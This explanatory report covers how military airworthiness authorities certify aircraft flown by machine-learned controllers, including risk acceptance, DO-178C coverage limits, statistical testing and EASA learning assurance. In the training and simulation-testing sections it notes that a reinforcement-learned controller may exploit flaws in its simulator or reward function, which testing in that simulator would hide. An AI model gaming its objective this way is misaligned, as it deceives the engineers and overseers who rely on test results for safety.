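# Airworthiness certification and run-time assurance for AI-flown military aircraft

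## How a military aircraft is approved to fly

An aircraft is airworthy if it is safe to fly within stated limits. Before a military aircraft flies, an airworthiness authority, separate from the programme that buys the aircraft, compares the design with a written list of criteria and decides whether to approve it. This procedure suits designs that people have specified in advance, such as a wing that must carry a given load or a program that must give a known output for a known input. Since the early 2020s the US Air Force has also flown jets controlled by machine-learned software, and nobody specifies in advance what such software should do in every situation. Engineers therefore need further methods to certify these aircraft. One of these is run-time assurance, which checks the software's behaviour in flight and overrides it when it risks breaching a safety limit.

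Two US Air Force projects have made the question practical. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 test aircraft that experimental software can fly while a safety pilot on board is ready to disengage the software. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters.

### Why armed forces approve their own aircraft

In United States civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate to a design that meets the minimum standards in federal regulations. Those standards are meant for airliners, business jets and light aircraft, not for aircraft that release weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) therefore requires a military assessment of nearly every aircraft that the department owns, leases, operates or modifies, with risk management "adapted to DoD-unique mission requirements".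 The Department of the Air Force's instruction 62-601, *Airworthiness* (2024), warns engineers that some military mission equipment may not be fully certifiable under civil rules. A separate military process also allows for the demands of war. Under the Department of the Air Force's higher-level policy directive, *Airworthiness* (2025), commanders may still fly a mission when a timely assessment is not feasible, provided that they take prudent precautions.

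The civil and military systems overlap. The Air Force must obtain FAA type certification for any converted civil design used mainly to carry passengers. For other aircraft, its engineers may base a military approval on an FAA certificate if they address every difference in configuration, use and operating environment.

The civil and military systems also treat a design that falls short differently, and this difference matters more for AI. A civil applicant must meet each applicable standard or show that an alternative is equally safe. A military programme may leave a criterion unmet if engineers identify the resulting hazard and judge how large the risk is, and an official of the right rank accepts that risk on the record. A learned controller (software, usually a neural network, whose mapping from aircraft state to command comes from training) can therefore fail a software criterion and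 still fly. An uncrewed aircraft poses no risk to a crew on board, but the Department of Defense still requires programmes to identify and accept the risks to people on the ground, property and the environment.

### Who the authorities are

Each US military department appoints its own airworthiness authority, at the level of a general, an admiral or a senior civilian executive. The authority's office must be independent enough of both buyers and operators to assess a design objectively. In the Air Force, the authority is the commander of Air Force Materiel Command, but a Technical Airworthiness Authority does most of the work. This official, the director of engineering at the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center in Ohio, approves the criteria for each aircraft, assesses compliance and issues approvals. Lily Arcusa held the post in July 2026, according to the center's *LCID 2026* (2026).

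Naval Air Systems Command approves US Navy aircraft to fly by issuing flight clearances. The US Army's aviation engineers at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama issue airworthiness releases for Army aircraft. In the United Kingdom, the Military Aviation Authority regulates and certifies military aircraft types, and a Release To Service Authority in each service authorises them for use.

### The certification basis

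Under the 2022 edition of instruction 62-601, which the Air Force amended in April 2024, an aircraft is approved through a series of documents. The Air Force issued a new edition on 30 June 2025, which may have changed some details of the steps. The Air Force Test Center's *Airworthiness* (2025) gives the new edition precedence over the centre's own older rules.

The programme's chief engineer begins with an airworthiness plan. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Airworthiness Process Overview and Terminology* (2021) describes the plan as an agreement between the programme office and the Technical Airworthiness Authority on how to obtain an approval and keep it for as long as the aircraft is in use. The authority must approve the plan before the programme awards a contract, so the programme can require the necessary data in the contract instead of buying test data from a manufacturer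 afterwards, which is slow and expensive.

Next the chief engineer draws up the certification basis, the agreed list of criteria, standards and methods of compliance against which the authority will judge this aircraft. The list is based on MIL-HDBK-516C, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, a Pentagon handbook that the Air Force maintains. Its seventeen sections of criteria, numbered 4 to 20, cover subjects including systems engineering, structures, propulsion, avionics, electrical systems, maintenance, weapons and materials. A learned controller that moves the control surfaces would fall under at least sections 6 (flight technology), 14 (system safety) and 15 (computer systems and software).

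Engineers tailor the handbook to the aircraft. They leave out criteria that do not apply, such as passenger safety for a jet that carries no passengers, and set the required level for those that do. In *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process*, a 2017 briefing from the Air Force's airworthiness office, Mueller explains criteria, standards and methods of compliance by analogy with the high jump. The criterion is that the athlete must clear the bar without knocking it off, which is not negotiable. The standard is the height of the bar, which differs between athletes as it does between a fighter and a tanker. The method of compliance is the kind of proof: a measured jump (test), an unmeasured jump (demonstration), or evidence of having cleared the height before (similarity). For a learned controller, the criterion can stay the same, but the difficulty is that engineers have to agree on the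 standard and on what would count as proof.

The handbook's current lettered edition dates from 12 December 2014, and the Air Force's 2025 policy directive still cites that date. The Air Force has since amended the handbook through change notices. The *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library*, a collection of public documents from the consulting firm Dayton Aerospace, includes a ninth notice, dated 25 November 2024, and an October 2022 Air Force advisory on AI in safety-critical functions.

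### The compliance report

As the design matures, the programme gathers evidence from analysis, ground tests and flight tests. The chief engineer sets it out in a compliance report, which maps the data to each criterion and records whether competent engineers judge that the data show compliance. For each criterion the design does not meet, the report also gives the hazard, the risk level and any operating limits that might reduce the risk.

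In Mueller's terms, the programme office *shows* compliance and the authority *finds* compliance. Specialists working for the Technical Airworthiness Authority review the report and reach their own findings. An Airworthiness Board of senior engineers, with a member from the Air Force Safety Center, then advises on whether to approve it. Manufacturers and programme staff may attend the board's deliberations only as advisers.

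The Department of the Air Force expects any aircraft still in development to have unmet criteria. The chief engineer tells the test organisation about the resulting hazards so that the two can agree on limits for the test flights.

### From severity and probability to a signature

An unmet criterion indicates a possible hazard, and the programme manager must either eliminate the hazard or get the risk accepted before the authority will approve the aircraft. Engineers assess the risk using MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, the Pentagon's system safety standard (cited in Department of the Air Force, 2026). They place the worst credible result in one of four severity categories and estimate how often it would happen.

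The instruction's severity table defines a catastrophic mishap as one that could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, do irreversible significant harm to the environment, or cost $10 million or more. A critical mishap could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. A marginal mishap could cause lost working days or cost at least $100,000, and a negligible one falls below those thresholds. The Air Force measures probability in mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. The table below lists the frequency bands from Mueller's briefing, the risk level that MIL-STD-882E assigns to a catastrophic mishap in each band, and the acquisition official who may accept that level.

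| Mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | Probability | Risk level if catastrophic | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | Frequent | High | Service's acquisition executive |
| 10 to 100 | Probable | High | Service's acquisition executive |
| 1 to 10 | Occasional | High | Service's acquisition executive |
| 0.01 to 1 | Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | Improbable | Medium | Programme manager |

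Suppose an uncrewed jet costs $25 million and engineers expect a flaw in its flight software to destroy one aircraft every 200,000 flight hours. The price alone makes the loss catastrophic, even though nobody is on board and the jet flies over an empty range. The expected rate is 0.5 losses per 100,000 hours, which falls in the remote band, and a catastrophic loss in that band is a serious risk. The programme manager must take the assessment to the Technical Airworthiness Authority for coordination and then ask the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, to accept the risk. If the estimate were 3 losses per 100,000 hours, the risk would be high. The commander of Air Force Materiel Command would also have to coordinate, and the acquisition executive would decide whether to accept the risk.

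To bring the risk down to medium, the programme would have to show a rate below one loss in ten million flight hours. Flight testing cannot establish this, because a fleet of 100 jets flying 300 hours a year each would need 333 years to fly that many hours, and about three times as long without a single loss to show the rate with 95 per cent confidence. For mechanical parts, engineers instead calculate the rate from known failure rates and the number of backups. Software fails when its inputs trigger an existing flaw rather than through wear, so past flight hours are weak evidence of how it will behave in untried conditions. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers therefore rate a software function by the severity of the possible mishap and by how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. The rating determines how rigorously they must design, analyse and test it. Software that acts alone,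 with no way for a person or another system to intervene, falls in the highest category of control.

Programmes used to go back to acquisition officials several times during testing to have risks accepted. Under the April 2024 amendment, a major programme's acquisition executive accepts the high risks inherent in the design once, before first flight. The Air Force Test Center then manages the risks of the test campaign, but the programme must report any new high risk to the executive immediately. For experiments, the amendment puts assessment, acceptance and approval within the chain of command of organisations such as the test centre and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Department of the Air Force forecast that its overall streamlining would cut the laboratory's workload by 50 to 75 per cent. However, the people who judge an experimental aircraft are now organisationally closer to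 the people who want to fly it, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that Pentagon policy demands.

### Flight release or type certificate

Once the right official has accepted the remaining risks, the Technical Airworthiness Authority can issue one of two approvals. One, the Military Type Certificate, is for a complete design that substantially complies with its certification basis, which normally means only low and medium risks remain. A serious or high risk counts as evidence against substantial compliance, but the authority may still issue the certificate. The certificate fixes the configuration and the service life.

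A Military Flight Release is for a design that does not yet comply fully enough for a type certificate. It carries restrictions and expires on a set date or at an event such as the end of a test programme. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Airworthiness Approvals* (2022), programmes need a flight release for any developmental configuration in flight test, even if the basic aircraft already holds a type certificate. The authority may also grant one for operational use when a design does not qualify for a certificate. A special flight release is for aircraft whose compliance with an approved certification basis has not been determined. The authority grants it only by exception, when a standard assessment is not reasonably possible and there is a compelling military need to fly. A flight release suits experimental AI software on a modified fighter because limits on the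 flying make up for gaps in the evidence about the design.

Both approvals apply to a design. For each aircraft, the programme manager also signs a Military Certificate of Airworthiness, which confirms that the airframe matches the approved configuration and is in a condition for safe operation. If a new serious or high risk is found, the authority may replace a type certificate with a flight release until the programme has dealt with the problem.

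A change to the documented configuration, restrictions, intended use or accepted risks requires a new approval, though engineers with delegated powers can sign some flight releases themselves. Needing a new approval is awkward for software that its developers expect to retrain often. Arcusa told an industry audience in July 2026 that the Air Force was moving towards a tailored, risk-based process that would let a new programme or an experimental aircraft skip irrelevant criteria. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's account of the event gives no figures on how much time the reform has saved.

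### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

Engineers use four terms for different parts of this work. Verification means checking that a product meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that those requirements are right for the job. For example, an autopilot's specification might allow it to deviate 50 feet from the chosen altitude. Engineers verify the autopilot by measuring its deviation in a flight test, and they validate the specification by checking whether 50 feet is tight enough for flying next to another jet. Assurance means both the planned work of producing evidence that a system is safe and the justified confidence that results. Certification is an authority's formal declaration that a design complies.

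Engineers can verify a behaviour only against a written requirement, and they write few of these when they develop a learned controller.

### How a learned controller is trained

The usual starting point is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear functions in between. Its adjustable numbers, the weights, are random at first. In reinforcement learning, engineers connect the network to a flight simulator and write a reward function, a formula that adds points for good results and subtracts points for bad ones. For example, it might add a few points for each moment spent behind an opponent and subtract many for hitting the ground. At each time step t, the network receives the state of the simulated aircraft and issues a command, and the simulator returns the next state and a reward r(t). A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the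 expected value of the sum r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over millions of steps or more, commands that tend to lead to higher totals become more likely. Engineers don't specify how to fly a turn, so the network learns whatever way of turning scored well in the simulator, including any trick that works only because the simulator or the reward function is slightly wrong.

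Engineers normally freeze the weights before flight, so the finished network is a fixed function from one list of numbers to another. The inputs might be airspeed, altitude, attitude, rotation rates and angle of attack, and, for air combat, the relative position and velocity of other aircraft. The outputs, a shorter list, may be stick, rudder and throttle positions, or higher-level targets such as a heading, speed or turn rate, which a conventional flight-control computer then carries out. The network repeats this calculation many times a second. With the random sampling used in training switched off, the same inputs always produce the same outputs, so in that narrow sense the network is as predictable as ordinary code. But none of its thousands or millions of weights corresponds to a line in a specification. An engineer filling in a compliance report has the reward function and a record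 of simulated and real flights, but no written requirement that gives the correct command for a particular state.

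## What DO-178C asks and where learned controllers fall short

Civil aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, depends on the written requirements that a learned controller lacks. The US standards body RTCA issued the first version in 1982, rewrote it in 1992 and published the current version in 2011. No law makes it compulsory. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard as an acceptable way, though not the only way, to show that software meets the civil rules. A company that chooses to use it must follow every part that applies.

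### Levels A to E

Engineers first identify the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one failed. They then give each item of software a level from A to E, based on the worst failure condition it can contribute to. Webber's *Industry Safety Levels vs Aerospace Use Cases* (2025) lists flight control and terrain warning as typical Level A functions. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

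| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, multiple deaths | 71 | Every statement, every decision both ways, every condition on its own |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement, every decision both ways |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 62 | Every statement |
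| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No set amount |

DO-178C's levels stand in for the probability that software will fail, which nobody knows how to calculate. For a function such as flight control, civil aviation engineers aim for a probability of failure of no more than one in a billion per hour, as Levy and Perl explain in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). Engineers can calculate whether mechanical parts meet that target, but DO-178C contains no such calculation for software. Instead, developers do more work on software that could do more harm, on the assumption that stricter development leaves fewer errors.

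### From requirement to code and back

At Level A, that work depends on tracing in both directions through four layers: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. For example, a system requirement might be to alert the pilot below 500 feet if the landing gear is not down. A high-level software requirement then defines which altitude and gear signals to use. A low-level requirement specifies the comparison, and a programmer implements it as a line of code with two conditions. An auditor must be able to trace the system requirement down to that line and its tests, and trace the line back up to the system requirement.

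The upward trace finds extraneous code, which is code that no requirement calls for. Suppose the programmer also added a line, not covered by any requirement, that silences the warning after ten seconds. Zietsman notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) that extraneous code counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

Reviewers check each layer before the next one depends on it. They look for requirements that are ambiguous, contradict one another or cannot be tested. Under DO-178C, the evidence must also pass review by someone other than the person who produced it, and stricter levels require more of the checking to be independent in this way.

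Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code, so they know the right answer in advance. At 499 feet with the gear up, the warning must sound, and at 501 feet it must not. They then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that these tests have exercised. For the landing-gear line, a single test at 400 feet with the gear up executes every statement. A second test, say at 600 feet with the gear up, produces no warning, so the two tests together exercise the decision both ways. Level A software must also meet modified condition/decision coverage, which requires showing that each of the two conditions can change the result by itself. That takes a third test, at 400 feet with the gear down.

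Coverage checks the requirements and the tests. If every requirement has a passing test but some code has never run, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. According to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, developers usually fill such gaps with further tests based on low-level requirements, and coverage analysis also exposes dead code that can never run.

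### How military programmes use it

Armed forces don't have to use DO-178C either, but many military programmes do. LDRA's *The adoption of DO-178C in military applications* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells software-testing tools, gives mostly practical reasons. Suppliers already know the standard from civil work, more programmers have experience with it, and a company can sell the same equipment in both markets. In LDRA's scheme, DO-178C supplies evidence for Section 15 of MIL-HDBK-516, on computer systems and software. Other civil standards and safety analyses cover the sections on systems engineering and system safety. Where the documents conflict, the certification authority decides which prevails.

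Section 15 covers the computers that run the code as well as the code itself. Air Force engineers trace each safety-critical function, one whose failure could destroy the aircraft or kill people, through the processors and software that support it. This "thread analysis" identifies the tests, simulations and analyses that the function needs. Engineers also deliberately cause failures to see whether the function keeps working. The US Air Force's *Multicore Processor Environments Supporting Safety Critical Functions* (2022), an advisory on chips with several processing cores, includes draft additions to Section 15. One would require programmes to disable any chip feature that could make the processing non-deterministic.

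Other countries combine civil and military rules in similar ways. *Aviation Software*, from Australia's military authority DASA, requires programmes to combine software safety with software assurance. Britain's Ministry of Defence encourages DO-178 but lets a programme agree on other methods that are at least as effective. It may also impose extra duties where DO-178's methods might not be sufficient. In principle, a British programme could therefore certify a learned controller by another route if it could show that the route was at least as effective.

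The Pentagon published MIL-HDBK-516D, the first new edition of the American airworthiness handbook since 2014, on 29 May 2026 (lesliehenry1, *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, 2026). The new edition drops the criterion statements and keeps only standards and methods of compliance. It also separates the checks that engineers must finish before flight testing from those that can wait until operations. Dayton Aerospace predicted in *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025) that existing contracts would stay with the 2014 edition, 516C, while new ones used 516D, so both are likely to remain in use for years.

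Dayton Aerospace also expected the new edition to remove most criteria about how developers work and to give each standard a measurable result. This could help learned controllers a little, because training produces few of the documents that conventional programming does. But a programme would then have to demonstrate the result, which is the main difficulty with a neural network.

### A small network goes through the steps

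Suppose engineers train a network to hold a jet about 500 feet behind its leader. The network receives ten numbers, including distance, closing speed and bank angle, and passes them through two layers of 50 units each. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results to a constant. If the total is positive, the unit passes it on and is called "on". Otherwise, it passes on zero and is called "off". A last step combines the second layer's outputs into three commands, for roll, pitch and throttle. The whole network has 3,253 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards.

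The first steps work for a learned controller. Engineers can write a system requirement, such as staying between 450 and 550 feet behind the leader. They can also write low-level requirements for the arithmetic, which is to multiply, add, replace negative totals with zero, and repeat for the next layer. A programmer can implement these in about twenty lines, and an auditor can trace every line to a low-level requirement.

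Traceability fails at the weights. Suppose a reviewer asks which requirement explains why the weight connecting closing speed to the twelfth unit is 0.317. The developers could complete the paperwork by writing a requirement that this weight shall be 0.317, but they would have copied the requirement from the product. If training had ended with a weight of 0.452, they would have written that instead. According to Zietsman, the training process and the weights take the place of source code, and the requirements specify neither.

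A conventional autopilot also contains tuned numbers, but a control engineer can say what each one is for. One number might set how much throttle the autopilot adds for every ten feet of error, and the engineer can calculate how doubling it would affect the aircraft's stability. The 0.317 has no separate function like this, because its effect on the throttle depends on thousands of other weights and on which units are on.

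The upward trace also no longer reveals unwanted functions. For example, the network might learn to brake hard whenever the leader banks beyond 60 degrees, because doing so scored well in a slightly inaccurate simulator. In ordinary software, this behaviour would need its own code, which a reviewer could find and question, but in the network it is spread over the same weights that produce the good behaviour.

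Structural coverage works least well for a learned controller. Processing one set of ten inputs runs every loop and statement in the program. The program's main decision is whether a unit's total is positive, and in a single pass some units will almost certainly be on and others off, so the decision goes both ways. Because that decision has only one condition, the same pass also achieves the strictest form of coverage. The landing-gear warning needed three tests for one line of logic, but one test meets the Level A coverage measure for the entire controller while showing engineers how it behaves in only one situation.

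The pattern of units that are on and off varies from one situation to another. While the pattern stays the same, each command is a weighted sum of the ten inputs plus a constant. When a unit switches, this formula changes. A hundred on/off units allow up to 2^100 patterns, or about 1.3 × 10^30, but ten inputs cannot produce all of them. By a standard geometric count, the first layer can divide the ten-dimensional space of inputs into at most about 13 billion regions, and the second layer can divide each of those into at most about 13 billion smaller ones. The network can therefore produce at most roughly 1.8 × 10^20 patterns. At a million tests a second, trying each of that many patterns once would take nearly six million years.

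Ordinary programs also have too many possible paths to test them all. A program with 100 independent yes/no decisions has 2^100. Engineers accept this because each decision has a requirement and a meaning, so they can mostly review and test the decisions one at a time. They cannot do the same with the units of a neural network. A stricter coverage rule could require tests to switch every unit on and off at least once, but engineers would still have no written statement of the correct command to compare with the network's output.

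### Randomness is not the main difficulty

A neural network with frozen weights and no random sampling always gives the same output for the same input, so randomness does not explain why DO-178C breaks down for it. Many accounts still blame randomness. Zietsman attributes the breakdown to AI being non-deterministic, and the US Air Force has described neural networks in the same way. That description does fit a chatbot that picks its next word partly by chance.

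Flight software must finish each calculation on time, and this is easier to certify for such a network than for ordinary code. The network does nearly the same arithmetic for every input, so its running time barely changes, whereas engineers often struggle to find the slowest path through a program with many branches.

When variation does occur, it often comes from the hardware. Processing cores that share memory can delay one another, which is why the Air Force wrote its advisory on multicore chips. Rounding can also change a total if the cores add the numbers in a varying order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) - 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 - 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Conventional flight software is subject to the same effects, and engineers can remove them by keeping the order of operations constant and disabling the features that cause them.

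A programme that focuses on randomness may therefore misdirect its effort, because it could remove all randomness and still be unable to trace the weights to a requirement. Zietsman quotes a more exact description from a European study of neural networks: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Training makes the network likely to meet its requirements but does not guarantee it, even if the finished network is fully repeatable.

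### Why testing alone cannot fill the gap

Engineers who cannot explain a controller's weights could try to show that it is safe through flight testing alone, but they would need about 3/r hours without a failure to claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than r per hour. This assumes that failures occur independently at a constant rate. A controller with a failure rate of r then has a probability of e^(−rT) of flying T hours without a failure. The test must be long enough to reduce that probability to 5 per cent. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3.

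Even a deterministic controller can have a failure rate in this sense, because the weather and other aircraft determine which situations it encounters. The table applies the rule to three rates and to a fleet of 100 jets that each fly 300 hours a year.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 10 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 1,000 years |
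| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 100,000 years |

The first row is the boundary between high and serious risk for a catastrophic mishap on the US military scale. A large fleet could collect enough evidence to demonstrate that rate within its service life, but not before its first flight. The civil target for flight control, in the last row, is not practical to demonstrate by testing. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If the developers then retrained the controller to fix the fault, they would have a different controller and could not simply carry the old hours over.

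Testing in simulation measures only the failure rate in the simulator, even though ten thousand copies, each running at 100 times real speed, would get through three billion hours in about four months. Levy and Perl, who favour statistical testing of neural networks, concede that the result depends on how well the testers choose their samples. Combat makes this worse, because an opponent will look for situations the testers left out. Learned controllers add a problem of their own. If the network trained in the same simulator and learned to exploit an error in it, more hours there will make the exploit look like good flying.

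The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, yet nobody tests an airliner's flight-control program for three billion hours before approving it. Authorities trust the program largely because people wrote down what it should do, reviewed it, and traced every line of code to a requirement. Testing only has to confirm what this work already supports. Most of that support is missing for a learned controller, so testing would have to provide nearly all the evidence.

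### The Air Force's advisory AA-22-02

The US Air Force officially acknowledged the problem on 26 October 2022 in advisory AA-22-02, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*. In it, the service's Technical Airworthiness Authority warned programmes that software that learns its behaviour instead of following pre-programmed rules typically does not meet all of the verification expectations in Section 15, and that the usual testing and analysis may be insufficient to verify it fully. A learned controller may well satisfy many Section 15 criteria, such as those on the computer that runs it, so the finding is milder than some summaries suggest.

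The authority advised that programmes using learned software in safety-critical functions may have to develop "specific architectures" and a tailored set of standards and methods of compliance. It also advised them to consult the Air Force's specialists early in development. It did not describe a suitable architecture or propose wording for the tailored standards.

Its advisory on multicore processors, which has the same date, gives fuller guidance. Air Force engineers had been studying those chips since 2016. They concluded that Section 15 needed no new criteria, and they attached a long table of additional standards, each with its own method of compliance, for programmes to copy into their certification basis. A programme with a neural network has no such table and must negotiate its own. Perhaps the engineers had less experience with AI by then. The task may also differ in kind, since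 the problem with a multicore chip is sharing memory and time, which engineers know how to specify.

US Air Force guidance requires programmes to follow airworthiness bulletins but not advisories, so a programme could legally ignore the advisory AA-22-02. It would gain little, because its chief engineer would still have to report every unmet Section 15 criterion as a possible hazard.

The advisory still appears to be in force. Dayton Aerospace listed it among current Air Force documents in a library whose newest entry dates from June 2025, and keeps superseded documents in a separate archive. The new handbook does not automatically cancel the advisory, because the authority applied it to all versions of MIL-HDBK-516. Dayton Aerospace's public accounts of the new edition do not mention AI, so it is unclear whether the revised Section 15 incorporates any of the advisory's content.

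### The case for keeping DO-178C

Levy and Perl report that no recorded commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178C. Few engineering methods have a comparable record over three decades and so many flights. An authority would need a very good reason to accept weaker evidence for a neural network that does the same job.

That record depends on what counts as a software failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. DO-178C is good at making code match its requirements, but it relies on other work to make the requirements right. Backup hardware and trained crews also contributed to the record, and an uncrewed jet has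 no one on board to step in.

DO-178C is still useful on an aircraft with an AI pilot, because the network is only one part of the software. People can write complete requirements for the programs that read the sensors, move the control surfaces and manage the engine, and for the twenty lines of code that do the network's arithmetic. Civil standards bodies are drafting separate machine-learning rules to cover the weights, and researchers can mathematically prove some properties of small networks.

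Software's level depends on the worst failure it can contribute to. A learned controller that can command any movement of the control surfaces at any time can crash the aircraft, so it belongs at Level A. If other software can reliably override dangerous commands, as in run-time assurance, engineers can argue that the controller's errors no longer lead to a crash and that a lower level is enough. The Level A work then shifts to the overriding software, for which engineers can write requirements.

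## Assuring the neural network itself

Even at a lower assurance level, a network needs some supporting evidence, but engineers cannot trace its weights to requirements at any level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a civil regulator, therefore asks for evidence about the data, the training and the network's results on new inputs. EASA calls this learning assurance. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, an applicant must show that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. It must also show that the network generalises, meaning that it performs well on new inputs, and that the network remains stable under small disturbances.

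### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through tests of the code, the system and the whole aircraft. EASA adds a second V for machine learning, which makes a W. In the first half of the W, engineers specify, train and verify the network on ordinary computers. In the second half, they reproduce it on the aircraft's computer and check that it performs as well there.

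A tanker aircraft might use a neural network to estimate, from a camera image, the distance between its refuelling boom and the receiving aircraft. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023), a master's thesis on military aviation, uses such a system as its case study. The engineers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is meant to work, which might be distances of up to 100 feet, in daylight, with five types of receiver. They also write requirements for the network, such as an average error of no more than 0.5 feet.

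Next they collect images that cover the domain, each labelled with the true distance measured by another instrument. They train the network on one set, compare designs on a second and keep a third for the final test. EASA asks for written requirements on the completeness, accuracy and labelling of the data, so a reviewer can look for gaps, such as a lack of images with the sun behind the receiver. The engineers must also be able to trace each version of the network back through its training run to the raw data, so a reviewer can see where a weight came from, though not what it does.

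EASA has concentrated on offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples and engineers then freeze its weights. It prefers applicants not to rely on the quality of their training tools, and those who want credit for the training process must also qualify the tools.

The engineers then verify the trained network on the images they kept back. Suppose it is off by more than 2 feet on 1 per cent of 10,000 images. If those images are an independent random sample of what the camera will see in service, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 2.2 per cent. The added margin is √(ln 20 / (2n)) for n images, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many images. Learning theory provides other bounds, but Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that EASA accepts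 these are usually too loose for large networks.

In the second V, programmers rebuild the network for the aircraft's computer, following DO-178C. The flight version may round numbers more coarsely or add them in a different order, so its answers can differ slightly from those of the trained version. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, work out how much difference is acceptable. For the average error, the rule is:

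average error of flight version ≤ average error of trained version + largest difference between the two

If the trained network's average error on the test images is 0.4 feet and the limit is 0.5, the flight version may differ from it by up to 0.1 feet on any of those images. Valot and colleagues tested this approach on several industrial networks and found that flight versions could keep the verified properties even when they used less precise numbers.

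The software that translates a network for a specialised chip can also make the network harder to assure. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, found that TVM, a common machine-learning compiler, transforms the calculation so many times that engineers struggle to trace the result. They wrote a simpler compiler for one chip design and used it to run a small image-recognition network in simulation.

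### From a safety target to an error rate

Learning assurance leaves open how small the error has to be. Engineers do not set failure probabilities for conventional software, but Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require them for learned components. Because only the inputs vary for a frozen network, Pai defines its probability of failure as

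P(failure) = Σ w(x) P(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs x, P(x) is the probability of meeting x, and w(x) is 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Pai applies this to a system that warns pilots about no-entry signs at airports. The system must not fail to warn more than once in 1,000 flight hours. After dividing this allowance among the possible causes, Pai arrives at a target of 2 in 10,000 for the learned component, which looks at 12 successive images. Suppose the system confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least six of the 12. If misses in different images are independent, the network can miss 12 per cent of images and still meet the target. But successive images look alike, so glare that hides the sign in one might hide it in all 12. In that case, the network can miss only 0.02 per cent of images, a requirement 600 times stricter. An engineer who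 wrongly assumes independence could approve a network that misses signs far too often.

### Where the civil rules stand in late 2026

The main standard for learning assurance, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing it together. Their 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot still to address. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, now gives the target as 31 December 2026.

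The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning with frozen weights, and only where the hazard assessment calls for Level C or lower. A combat controller trained by reinforcement learning, with full command of the control surfaces, falls outside the standard both because of how it was trained and because it belongs at Level A. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue, and its study of what that issue would need is due in June 2027.

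EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal to apply the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act to aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal sets out a general framework, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit it to the regulations for each area of aviation. 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, a summary on a website, says the framework applies to AI that assists or cooperates with people, and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and those that keep learning in service. In September 2026 EASA (2026) still described the framework to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities as a proposal.

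EASA's technical guidance has gone further than its proposed rules. The published edition, Issue 02 of a concept paper from 2024, does not fully cover reinforcement learning and does not cover learned components at Levels A and B. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which nobody has to be present during the operation. These additions bring the guidance much closer to covering an uncrewed jet with an AI pilot. However, consultation on the draft closed only in August, and Christensen and colleagues still treated it as subject to change.

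The FAA works project by project. Its best-known case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA and Collins agreed in writing on how to show that the network complies at Level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that existing processes can be used for machine learning, but it is limited evidence because a pilot can ignore a poor suggestion with little consequence.

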